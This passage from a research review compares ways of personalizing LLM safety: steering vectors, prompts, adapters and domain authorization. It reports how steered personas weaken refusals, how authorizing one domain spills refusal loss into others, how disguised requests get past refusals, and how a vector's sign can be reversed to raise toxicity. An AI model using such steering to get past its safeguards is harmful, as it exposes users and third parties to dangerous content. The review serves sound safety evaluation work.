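PCMS intervenes only when a prompt's activations are unusually close to those for unwanted content. If a user wants to avoid several kinds of content, it combines the directions for those kinds, giving more weight to the ones most relevant to the prompt.

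An online summary of *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over violence, politics, sexuality and mental health. Usefulness is scored from 1 to 10 and unwanted content from 1 to 5.

| Method | Usefulness | Unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 8.51 | 3.36 |
| Examples in the prompt | 8.09 | 2.86 |
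| Retrieved text in the prompt | 8.15 | 2.82 |
| Steering, one pair (two versions) | 7.57 and 6.23 | 2.51 and 2.95 |
| Steering, unmatched averages | 5.80 | 1.43 |
| PCMS | 7.95 | 1.73 |

Unmatched averages removed the most unwanted content but lowered usefulness by 2.7 points, as one would expect if they also removed part of the topic. PCMS removed nearly as much and lowered usefulness by about 0.6 points. Accuracy on a mathematics test stayed at about 80%. GPT-4o sorted the training texts and scored the answers, which could have favoured the method. But human raters also found much less unwanted content with PCMS (1.79 against 3.52).

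### Steering towards preferred levels of toxicity

PCMS suppresses whole categories of content. In *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Diaconescu (2026) instead tried to match the level of toxicity that people prefer, using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated replies from language models. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity. Diaconescu measured the average gap between the scores of the model's reply and those of the reply the PRISM user had preferred.

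The first experiment used one steering vector for all users, made by subtracting the average activations for rejected replies from the average for preferred replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, it brought outputs 24% closer to the preferred levels at α = 0.6 and 31% closer at α = 0.3. These figures are averages over all 100 test prompts, although the abstract attributes them to the hardest prompts. The table shows the gaps by type of prompt.

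| Prompt type | No steering | α = 0.3 | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | +0.4% |
| Dependent on context | 0.0145 | 0.0151 | +4.2% |
| Borderline harmful | 0.0351 | 0.0237 | −32.5% |
| Safe but sensitive | 0.0311 | 0.0151 | −51.6% |

On the two hardest types, the improvement was therefore larger than the abstract suggests. But the gaps were small to begin with, averaging 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the result at α = 0.6 was statistically significant. General knowledge did not decline at that strength. At α = 2 the text broke down into repetition.

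Matching a user's preferences more closely doesn't always make a reply less toxic. When a user said that assisted suicide should be illegal, the reply the user preferred scored 0.163 for toxicity and the unsteered reply scored 0.118. The steered reply scored 0.047, further from the user's preference, because the model hedged when the user had wanted it to engage.

Diaconescu then gave each user a personal vector by combining four directions, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats:

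v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄.

One set of weights came from the toxicity of the replies a user had rated, with disliked replies counting for more. Another came from a statistical model of 26,762 choices by PRISM users. Diaconescu tested both sets by checking whether steering raised the probability of each user's preferred reply more than that of a rejected one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 59.9% of the time with the first set, 55.3% with the second and 54.3% with the shared vector.

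These differences are within sampling error, since the test had only 197 cases, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 59.9% is also the best result from several steering strengths. On toxicity, the second set of weights brought outputs 15–20% closer to the preferred levels, a smaller improvement than the shared vector's. Personal vectors produced more fluent text, but the thesis doesn't establish that they captured individual preferences better.

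*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives somewhat better evidence for personal weights. It compared seven methods on the same model, including a steering vector with a shared part and a personal part. Putting safety instructions and examples in the prompt narrowed the toxicity gap most, by 47.4%, while steering narrowed it by 34.6%. The researchers then checked whether each user's improvements fell in the categories to which that user was most sensitive. Steering was more targeted than the prompt, which did little better than it would have with randomly assigned user profiles and so mostly made replies milder for everyone.

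Both studies inferred sensitivity from ratings instead of asking people. If a user gives every reply the same rating, her inferred sensitivity equals the average toxicity of the replies she saw, even though she has expressed no preference. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure to toxic text as much as sensitivity to it.

### Authorizing one domain without opening others

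*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses users who need more access. It aims to let a provider answer requests in one professional domain while still refusing them in all others. The provider verifies the user's credentials, then loads a small adapter for each authorized domain. The adapters stay on the provider's servers, so the user can't alter or copy them.

They compared PALETTE with conditional activation steering, which changes activations only for prompts that resemble the authorized domain. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused requests outside that domain. Within the authorized domains, the model originally refused 93–98% of requests, and PALETTE lowered this to 3–10%.

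| Authorized domain | Requests tested | Original | Conditional steering | PALETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical security | Biosecurity | 93.3% | 46.1% | 75.2% |
| Chemical security | Cybersecurity | 98.0% | 49.6% | 98.7% |
| Chemical security | General harm | 99.3% | 79.1% | 97.7% |
| Biosecurity | Chemical security | 96.4% | 34.8% | 87.7% |
| Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | 98.0% | 41.0% | 97.5% |
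| Biosecurity | General harm | 99.3% | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemical security | 96.4% | 2.2% | 93.5% |
| Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | 93.3% | 12.3% | 85.4% |
| Cybersecurity | General harm | 99.3% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

PALETTE limited permissions to the authorized domains much better than steering did, but not completely. A user authorized only for chemical security would get past the refusal on about 25% of biosecurity questions, compared with 7% originally. Getting past the refusal didn't usually produce a correct answer. Across unauthorized domains, the model answered 7% of the questions correctly with PALETTE and 41% with conditional steering.

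The spillover was often largest between related subjects. In a separate test with five kinds of harmful content, authorizing violent content lowered the refusal rate for requests about illegal activity by 15 to 24 percentage points in four models. Tan and colleagues reduced this spillover by including borderline requests from related subjects among the examples the model must still refuse.

They also tested finer limits with a benchmark from *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, 2025), an earlier paper on adapting a model to different safety requirements while it runs. Each role in the benchmark has its own rules. For example, a game developer may ask for insults aimed at an enemy country but not at a religion. With PALETTE, Llama-2-7B handled 88% of the developer's permitted requests correctly and 96% of the forbidden ones. With conditional steering, it handled 82% of the permitted requests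 correctly but only 23% of the forbidden ones, because it had largely stopped refusing.

These rates may overstate how well the boundaries hold. The software detected refusals by keyword, and the main experiments used plain requests. In the audits of steered models, models that still refused plain requests often complied with disguised ones. PALETTE also assumes that the provider has already checked who the user is, which Tan and colleagues call an open problem.

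### The case for personal limits

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaging people's ratings treats their disagreement as noise. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone. A single limit on violent content could likewise be too loose for some users and too strict for others.

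Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* that the same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another, depending on their background or condition. Fasting tips, for example, could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. This is a reason to adapt limits to the user, but not necessarily to let the user choose them.

Some evidence suggests that people value setting their own limits. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025), participants described what they wanted to avoid in their social media feeds, including triggers for phobias and trauma, and a tool built filters from their descriptions. Participants reported feeling more in control. But one participant feared being judged for their filters, and a provider that stores such settings would hold a list of its users' vulnerabilities.

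Users may also find it hard to choose the right setting. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, considers a slider that would steer a model between cautious advice and encouragement to try new things. It warns that the slider could shift the burden of choosing onto people who may not know what kind of help they need when they ask for it.

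A filter can even put its user in danger. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of filters for hate against disabled people, recommends notifying users of threats because participants noted that hiding abuse might also hide a death threat. Similarly, a filter for crash descriptions should hide the graphic details from the user with the worn brakes but keep the warning that her brakes could fail.

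### The case for a floor

A user can accept risks to herself, but she can't accept them on behalf of other people. This is the main reason for a floor, a set of limits that no user can change. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers of rules:

- The model's provider must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
- The model's provider, or a company that builds a product with the model, may add its own restrictions and requirements.
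- Users may choose whatever they like within those bounds.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. For example, a user could ask for a rude assistant but not for one that helps make bombs.

Gârbacea favours personalization but wants all personalized models to meet minimum standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties. Providers could still personalize value-laden and emotionally charged topics, but only with transparency and user control. Regulators could hold every version to the same core rules, which answers the objection that personalization would leave them with billions of different systems to audit.

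The two proposals share a structure but leave much of the floor's content undefined. *Personalisation within bounds* doesn't say what belongs in the top tier beyond illegal content, and laws differ between countries. Private and public effects can also be hard to separate. For example, worn brakes endanger other drivers, so a warning about them belongs in the floor even if the user doesn't want it.

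A minimum level of safety is harder to enforce if users control the steering vector directly. Diaconescu warns that reversing the sign of a vector that reduces toxicity could increase toxicity. A provider can restrict the vector's sign and strength in its own product, but not once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

PALETTE sorts requests by whether they are legitimate for a particular user, so broader authorization leaves fewer requests to refuse. Its definition of the problem doesn't include a minimum set of restrictions for all users, though one could be added. The provider would have to decide separately which domains stay restricted regardless of a user's credentials.

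### Which trials test the floor?

None of the three trials fully tests whether minimum safeguards hold whatever settings a user chooses. A proper test would give the model the most permissive settings, then check whether it still refuses a fixed set of requests, both plain and disguised. It would also check whether essential warnings still appear under the strictest settings.

PCMS comes closest to testing whether a model keeps its minimum safeguards when users set their own limits. The online summary reports that the model kept refusing adversarial requests on two safety benchmarks, but gives no rates. This check is useful because steering towards harmless aims can weaken refusals, but the users in these tests wanted less unwanted content, so none of them were trying to loosen the minimum safeguards. The PRISM thesis measured toxicity but not whether the model still refused dangerous requests.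 PALETTE's tests show how well refusals hold outside an authorized domain or role, but don't identify requests that the model must refuse whatever the authorization.

*PresenceBench* (2026) counts failures of a mandatory safety floor, but its models adapt to the user's state instead of to limits the user has chosen. Human raters found 6 failures in 72 cases when the model followed the intended policy for adapting, and 1 in 72 without it. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +15.7). If the true difference were this large, a study would need about 150 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

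## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Most of the evidence so far compares a personalized model with the same model without personalization. A provider choosing between a prompt, a steering vector and an adapter needs tests that compare them using the same models, requests and judges. Few such tests exist. One measures how often prompted and steered models answer harmful requests, another measures many side effects of prompting, steering and fine-tuning, and others mainly compare how well prompts and steering produce a trait.

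### Twenty-five personalities in four models

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 25 personas based on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten personas had one trait set high or low, ten combined several traits, four imitated harmful characters such as a narcissist, and one was neutral.

The models received each persona through a system prompt of about 50 words, or through the same kind of prompt with five harmless example exchanges added. For steering, the researchers computed a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences, scaled it to length 1 and added it at eight layers:

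h′ = h + α Σ dₜvₜ.

Here vₜ is the vector for trait t, and dₜ is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one. A persona with two traits therefore gets the sum of two vectors. The main test used α = 1 and about 380 harmful requests on subjects such as medicine, fraud and privacy. Llama Guard classified the replies. The table gives the average attack success rate over all personas except the neutral one, which it lists separately.

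| Model | Neutral prompt | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the most dangerous method in Llama, while system prompts were the most dangerous in the other three models. A provider that tested only system prompts on Llama, or only steering on Gemma, would have missed the most dangerous method for that model.

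The averages for system prompts don't estimate the risk of ordinary custom instructions, because many of the personas were careless, hostile or manipulative. The prompt for a psychopathic character raised Gemma's rate to 53.3%, but providers are unlikely to offer such a character as a preference.

The low rates for steering in Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B are harder to interpret. Gemma's steered rate was between 9.5% and 11.7% for every persona, almost the same as with the neutral prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that these models resist steering. But every vector had length 1, and activations are larger in some models than in others, so a vector of that length could affect Llama strongly but barely affect Gemma. The researchers measured how strongly steering expressed the personas in Llama but not in the other models, where steering may have left refusals intact because it had little effect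 of any kind.

Reasoning in writing before answering did not remove the risk from personas in the two reasoning models tested. With system prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave unsafe answers to 21.5% of harmful requests and QwQ-32B to 23.3%.

### A kind persona that was safe only as a prompt

One persona that many users might choose is highly conscientious and highly agreeable. Its prompt describes someone organized, thorough, efficient, sympathetic, kind and warm. In Llama, the attack success rate was 3.8% with this prompt and 81.8% with the matching steering vectors, the highest rate of any steered persona. The increase appeared in all eight subject areas.

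The table compares this persona with one that is highly agreeable but otherwise average, the closest match to a wish for warm replies.

| Model | Agreeable, prompted | Agreeable, steered | Conscientious and agreeable, prompted | Conscientious and agreeable, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 72.3% | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
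| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

Prompts for warmth were sometimes harmful too. The agreeable prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate to 10.2%, from 2.8% with the neutral prompt. Warm prompts can therefore weaken refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompting and training for warmth both reduced accuracy as well.

Steering Qwen3.5-9B with several vectors at once can also make it more vulnerable to attack than steering it with any one of them. The attack success rate was 3.5% with high conscientiousness alone and 8.0% with high agreeableness alone, but 23.5% with both. A persona combining high conscientiousness, high extraversion and low agreeableness reached 44.5%, although none of its three vectors exceeded 5% alone. The sum of several vectors is usually longer than any one of them, which may explain part of the increase. Testing each trait separately is not enough if a provider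 lets users combine them.

### How good are the controls?

The obvious objection to the Llama result is that steering may simply have produced a stronger personality than the prompt did. Li, Yang and colleagues tested this by matching the two methods on 50 everyday prompts. Another language model rated how strongly each reply showed the intended traits, on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers then chose the one steering strength that came closest to the system prompts across three personas, which was α = 1, the strength they had already used. They repeated the safety test at that strength:

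| Persona in Llama-3.1-8B | System prompt | Steering at matched strength |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Combined harmful traits | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The careless persona was safer with steering than with a prompt, so steering was not more dangerous for every persona. This makes it unlikely that the matching method was biased against steering.

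But the match was only approximate for the persona that matters most here. Its strength differed by 0.41 points between the two methods, against an average of 0.22 for the three personas, and α = 0.75 would have been a slightly closer match. The paper doesn't give the direction of the gap, so steering may have expressed this persona more strongly than the prompt did. Attack success also rose with α, averaging 11.3% across five personas at α = 0.25, 33.8% at 0.5 and 54.8% at 1. A better match might therefore have lowered the 81.8% noticeably, but probably not to 3.8%.

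In the same test of strengths, steering with the conscientious, agreeable persona was at least as dangerous as steering with the careless one at all five strengths, the reverse of their order with prompts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the same reversal in a smaller test at α = 1, with rates of 51.2% for the conscientious, agreeable persona and 33.8% for the careless one. QwQ-32B did not show it clearly. Not every persona that is safe as a prompt is dangerous as a vector. Across all 24 personas in Llama, the rank correlation between the rates for prompts and for steering was −0.37, which was not statistically significant.

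Another control was meant to measure the effect of the example exchanges alone. With neutral examples and supposedly no persona, Llama's average rate was 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% without examples. But the results still varied with the persona supposedly omitted from the prompt, from 0.6% for the kind personas to 9.1% for the careless one. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that neutral examples carry hints of personality. A simpler explanation is that some persona text remained in the prompt. If so, we can learn little from this control about examples alone, although the results would suggest that neutral examples protect a model from a careless persona.

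The researchers attribute the Llama result to the conscientiousness vector pointing partly away from refusal, with an average cosine similarity of −0.16 to the refusal direction. Li and colleagues linked the same kind of overlap to unsafe answers in their audit of nine traits. The agreeableness vector also points away from refusal (−0.11), and the neuroticism vector points slightly towards it (+0.08).

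Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because steering towards either end of any of the five traits raised Llama's attack success rate above the neutral 3.8%. The vector for low conscientiousness points towards refusal and should have made the model more cautious, but it raised the rate to 29.5%. Perhaps adding any vector of this length at eight layers weakens Llama's refusals to some extent, and the direction determines how much. None of the reported controls tested this by adding random vectors of the same length.

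### SteerScope's wider comparison

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes SteerScope, a benchmark that compares 19 steering methods with two kinds of prompt, LoRA adapters and full fine-tuning. The researchers tested all 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One of the benchmark's 15 metrics measures how clearly replies express the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, and the other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

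The researchers converted each side effect to a fraction of its possible range and averaged the eleven:

combined side effect = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₁) / 11,

where D is positive if the behaviour became worse and negative if it improved. A score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. For methods with an adjustable strength, they plotted this score against concept expression at up to 14 strengths.

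No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompt baseline while keeping combined side effects as low. One of the strongest steering methods was a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's technique for imitating a prompt's effect on activations, applied at every layer. At the chosen steering strength, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

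A weakly steered model can have smaller side effects than a prompted one, but it also expresses the concept less. Steering can be useful when a user wants a trait to be stronger than the prompt makes it, if the extra side effects are acceptable.

SteerScope is also the only one of these studies with results for adapters. The table gives some of its English results for concepts in ordinary text. The first number is the gain in concept expression, and the second is the loss in how well replies address the user's question. Both qualities are scored from 0 to 2.

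| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 / 0.11 | 1.08 / 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 / 0.30 | 1.45 / 0.51 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 / 0.30 | 0.82 / 0.19 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.53 |
| Steering that imitates a prompt | 1.31 / 0.48 | 1.41 / 0.20 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.38 |

In the larger model, the adapter did worse than the concept-specific prompt on both measures. With the adapter, the smaller model expressed the concept slightly more strongly than with the prompt but answered the question less well. Results for full fine-tuning are less certain because they cover only 13 concepts in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one, compared with 50 for the other methods.

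The two prompts also had very different effects. In Gemma-2-9B, the fixed template produced more of the concept than the tailored prompt but reduced relevance far more. Whether prompting beats steering therefore depends on which prompt the researchers wrote.

Steering by difference of averages produced the smallest gain in both models. StyleVector and many of the vectors in the safety audits use the same basic calculation. Better-trained vectors might express a trait with less disturbance, but they would not necessarily preserve refusals better.

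### Little data and other languages

Per-user personalization often has to work with little data. In a test with only 24 labelled examples per concept, the steering method that imitates a prompt improved Gemma-2-9B's overall score by 0.91 points, while LoRA improved it by only 0.09. The overall score ranges from 0 to 2 and combines concept expression, relevance and fluency. LoRA learned only from the examples that showed the concept, so it had less data. The concept-specific prompt needed no examples and improved the score by 1.06.

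Prompts also worked more consistently across languages. The researchers trained the methods in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept-specific prompt kept 100% of its overall gain in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one, compared with 46% and 88% for difference-of-averages steering. In the smaller model, most methods still expressed the concept about as strongly, but 11 of the 13 with a substantial effect in English reduced the relevance of answers more in the other languages than in English. A vector that passes an English test could therefore give a Korean speaker less relevant answers.

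### What the combined score can hide

Five of SteerScope's eleven side effects concern safety and reliability:

- attack success on harmful requests
- false refusals of harmless requests
- social bias when a question lacks the information needed to answer it
- social bias when the question supplies that information
- accuracy on TruthfulQA

The paper graphs the results for refusal, bias and truthfulness separately, with a curve for each adjustable method, but gives no table of values. Its main conclusion is based on the combined score, which could hide a serious failure. If a method raised attack success from 5% to 49% and changed nothing else, its combined side effect would be 0.44 / 11 = 0.04, only a third of the score for the steering method that imitates a prompt.

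Opposite changes can also cancel out. If a vector made the model answer 20 more harmful requests in every 100 but also 20 more harmless ones, the two changes would add up to zero. Siu and colleagues' measure of entanglement avoids this problem.

Methods ranked differently on different side effects. Rankings on false refusal, in particular, correlated weakly or negatively with rankings on most other metrics, so a method with a good combined score could still be unusually likely to refuse harmless requests.

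The researchers also tested whether their conclusion depended on the choice of weights. They drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects and checked each time whether any other method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt with smaller side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figures were 88.6% and 92.1%. The prompt's advantage is therefore strong for someone who cares about all the side effects, but less certain for a provider concerned mainly with refusals.

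The safety tests were also fairly light. The attack test used 20 harmful requests per concept and cut replies off after 150 tokens. The requests were apparently undisguised, although earlier audits found the largest safety losses with disguised ones. The tests of bias and truthfulness asked the model to choose between fixed answers, so they can't show whether it would flatter a user or invent a detail in conversation.

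SteerScope's concepts aren't user preferences either. The researchers took 500 of them from a list of features that a sparse autoencoder found inside Gemma. The prompts told the model to bring up the concept even where it didn't fit the question. A provider is unlikely to do that for a user, and a preference for warm replies need not pull an answer off topic. Answers may therefore lose more relevance in SteerScope than they would with ordinary preferences. The safety losses could be larger or smaller, because a topic and a personality may affect refusals differently.

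### Where steering keeps up with prompting

Two studies suggest that steering works best for broad traits and worst for knowledge or exact requirements. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports the same 50-behaviour comparison as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, but attributes the prompted scores below to a Llama model instead of GPT-4. This makes the comparison fairer, although the paper names Llama 3.1 8B in one place and Llama-2-70B in another. Scores run from 0 to 100.

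| Kind of behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, but does not easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie. The ability to strengthen tendencies is worrying for safety, since hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the easiest behaviours to increase.

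The trait scores also don't measure how much each method harms the rest of the reply. Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while replies from the two prompted models averaged about 80 and about 88. These averages cover all trials, which may include steering strengths well above the best one, so they may overstate the harm from steering at a well-chosen strength.

As steering strength increased, trait expression rose to a peak and then fell, while relevance and coherence kept falling. A vector can therefore reach the same trait score at two strengths, one on each side of the peak. An evaluator comparing a vector with a prompt at the same trait score should use the lower strength, because replies at the higher one are less relevant and coherent. The paper also lists fine-tuning in its methods section but reports no results for it.

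In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how precise a steering target can be. They divided each target into three levels of precision. For a persona that values autonomy, the first level is to express autonomy in any way, the second is to express it through self-directed choices, and the third is to use the word "self-authored". They tested language style, personality and sentiment in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages their scores over the three models and three areas. Each score, from 0 to 4, combines how well the output meets the target with its relevance and fluency.

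| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Steering with a trained vector | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At the broadest level, the trained vector slightly outscored a prompt without examples but did not outscore a prompt with three examples. At the most exact level, the simple vector almost always failed. The prompts scored about the same at every level.

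A user who wants short, warm replies would probably find either prompting or steering adequate for warmth. If she also wanted every answer to end with the total price, a steering vector would be a poor choice. A provider could put the price requirement in a prompt and steer for tone, but the two may interact, so the combination would need its own safety test. Xu and colleagues tested one target at a time and didn't measure refusals.

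### Steering only the start of a reply

Some of steering's side effects may come from how long it lasts. Many steering methods change the activations at every token the model writes, while a prompt influences the reply from the beginning of the context. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested steering that starts at the last token of the prompt and stops soon afterwards, sometimes after that single token.

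They first show how steering one token could imitate an added prompt token. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from earlier tokens:

o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value from token j and aⱼ is its weight. Suppose the user's last token has weight 2 and value 1, and the rest of the context has weight 3 and value 0. A prompt token with weight 1 and value 4 would make the output

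(3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.

Without the prompt token, steering could change the user's last token to weight 3 and value 2. The output would then be (3 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (3 + 3), which is also 1.

Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can exactly match a prompt's effect on one attention head under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't extend to the whole model. The attention weights depend on the token being processed, so a vector that matches at one point in the reply may not match at another. The error is at most proportional to the distance from the states where the match is exact. Longer prompts are generally harder to match.

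In tests on four models and five tasks, brief steering often kept much of the intended effect and harmed general abilities less than continuous steering did. It balanced the intended effect against this harm about as well as prompting did, and sometimes better. This is a counterpoint to SteerScope, because it suggests that some of steering's disadvantage may come from applying it for too long. But the comparison covers side effects on general abilities, not on safeguards. Steering briefly at the start of a reply could be especially risky for refusals, since a model often decides whether to refuse in its first few words.

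### Why the rankings differ

In *Persona Non Grata*, prompts produced more unsafe answers than steering in three models. SteerScope tested two other models and found that its main prompt had the best balance of effect and side effects. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies used different kinds of prompts and measured different things. The prompts in *Persona Non Grata* described characters, many of them hostile, and playing a hostile character can call for unsafe answers. SteerScope's prompts mostly asked the model to mention a subject, which seldom calls for relaxing a refusal. SteerScope also counted losses in fluency, mathematics and relevance, which the attack success rate used in *Persona Non Grata* leaves out.

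Even within one study, the method that is safer on average can be less safe for a particular persona. In Qwen3.5-9B, steering was on average much safer than system prompts across all the personas (9.4% against 25.2%), but the prompt was safer for the conscientious, agreeable persona (7.5% against 23.5%). A provider that offers only pleasant personalities should test those personalities rather than rely on an average that includes psychopathy.

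The results depend on the model as well as the trait. Li, Yang and colleagues found that personas ranked similarly under system prompts in all four models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.96, so a prompt that is dangerous in one model may also be dangerous in another. The results for steering transferred much less reliably. *SteeringControl* (2025), an early version of the SteeringSafety benchmark, likewise found that the success of steering depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Such results are even harder to compare when the interventions are not matched in strength.

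### Memory is missing from the comparison

None of these comparisons includes long-term memory. PS-Bench found that memories weakened refusals, but it used different models, requests and judges, so we can't tell from its rates whether memory is safer than a prompt or a steering vector. The studies also used invented personas, concepts or behaviours instead of real users' histories.

In a fairer test, the evaluator would turn one user's history into stored memories, a written prompt, an adapter and a steering vector. The evaluator would match all four on warmth and brevity, then send each version the same harmful requests, false claims and questions about worn brakes. Memory would be the hardest to match because its effect depends on which records the software retrieves. The evaluator would have to measure that effect separately for each kind of question.
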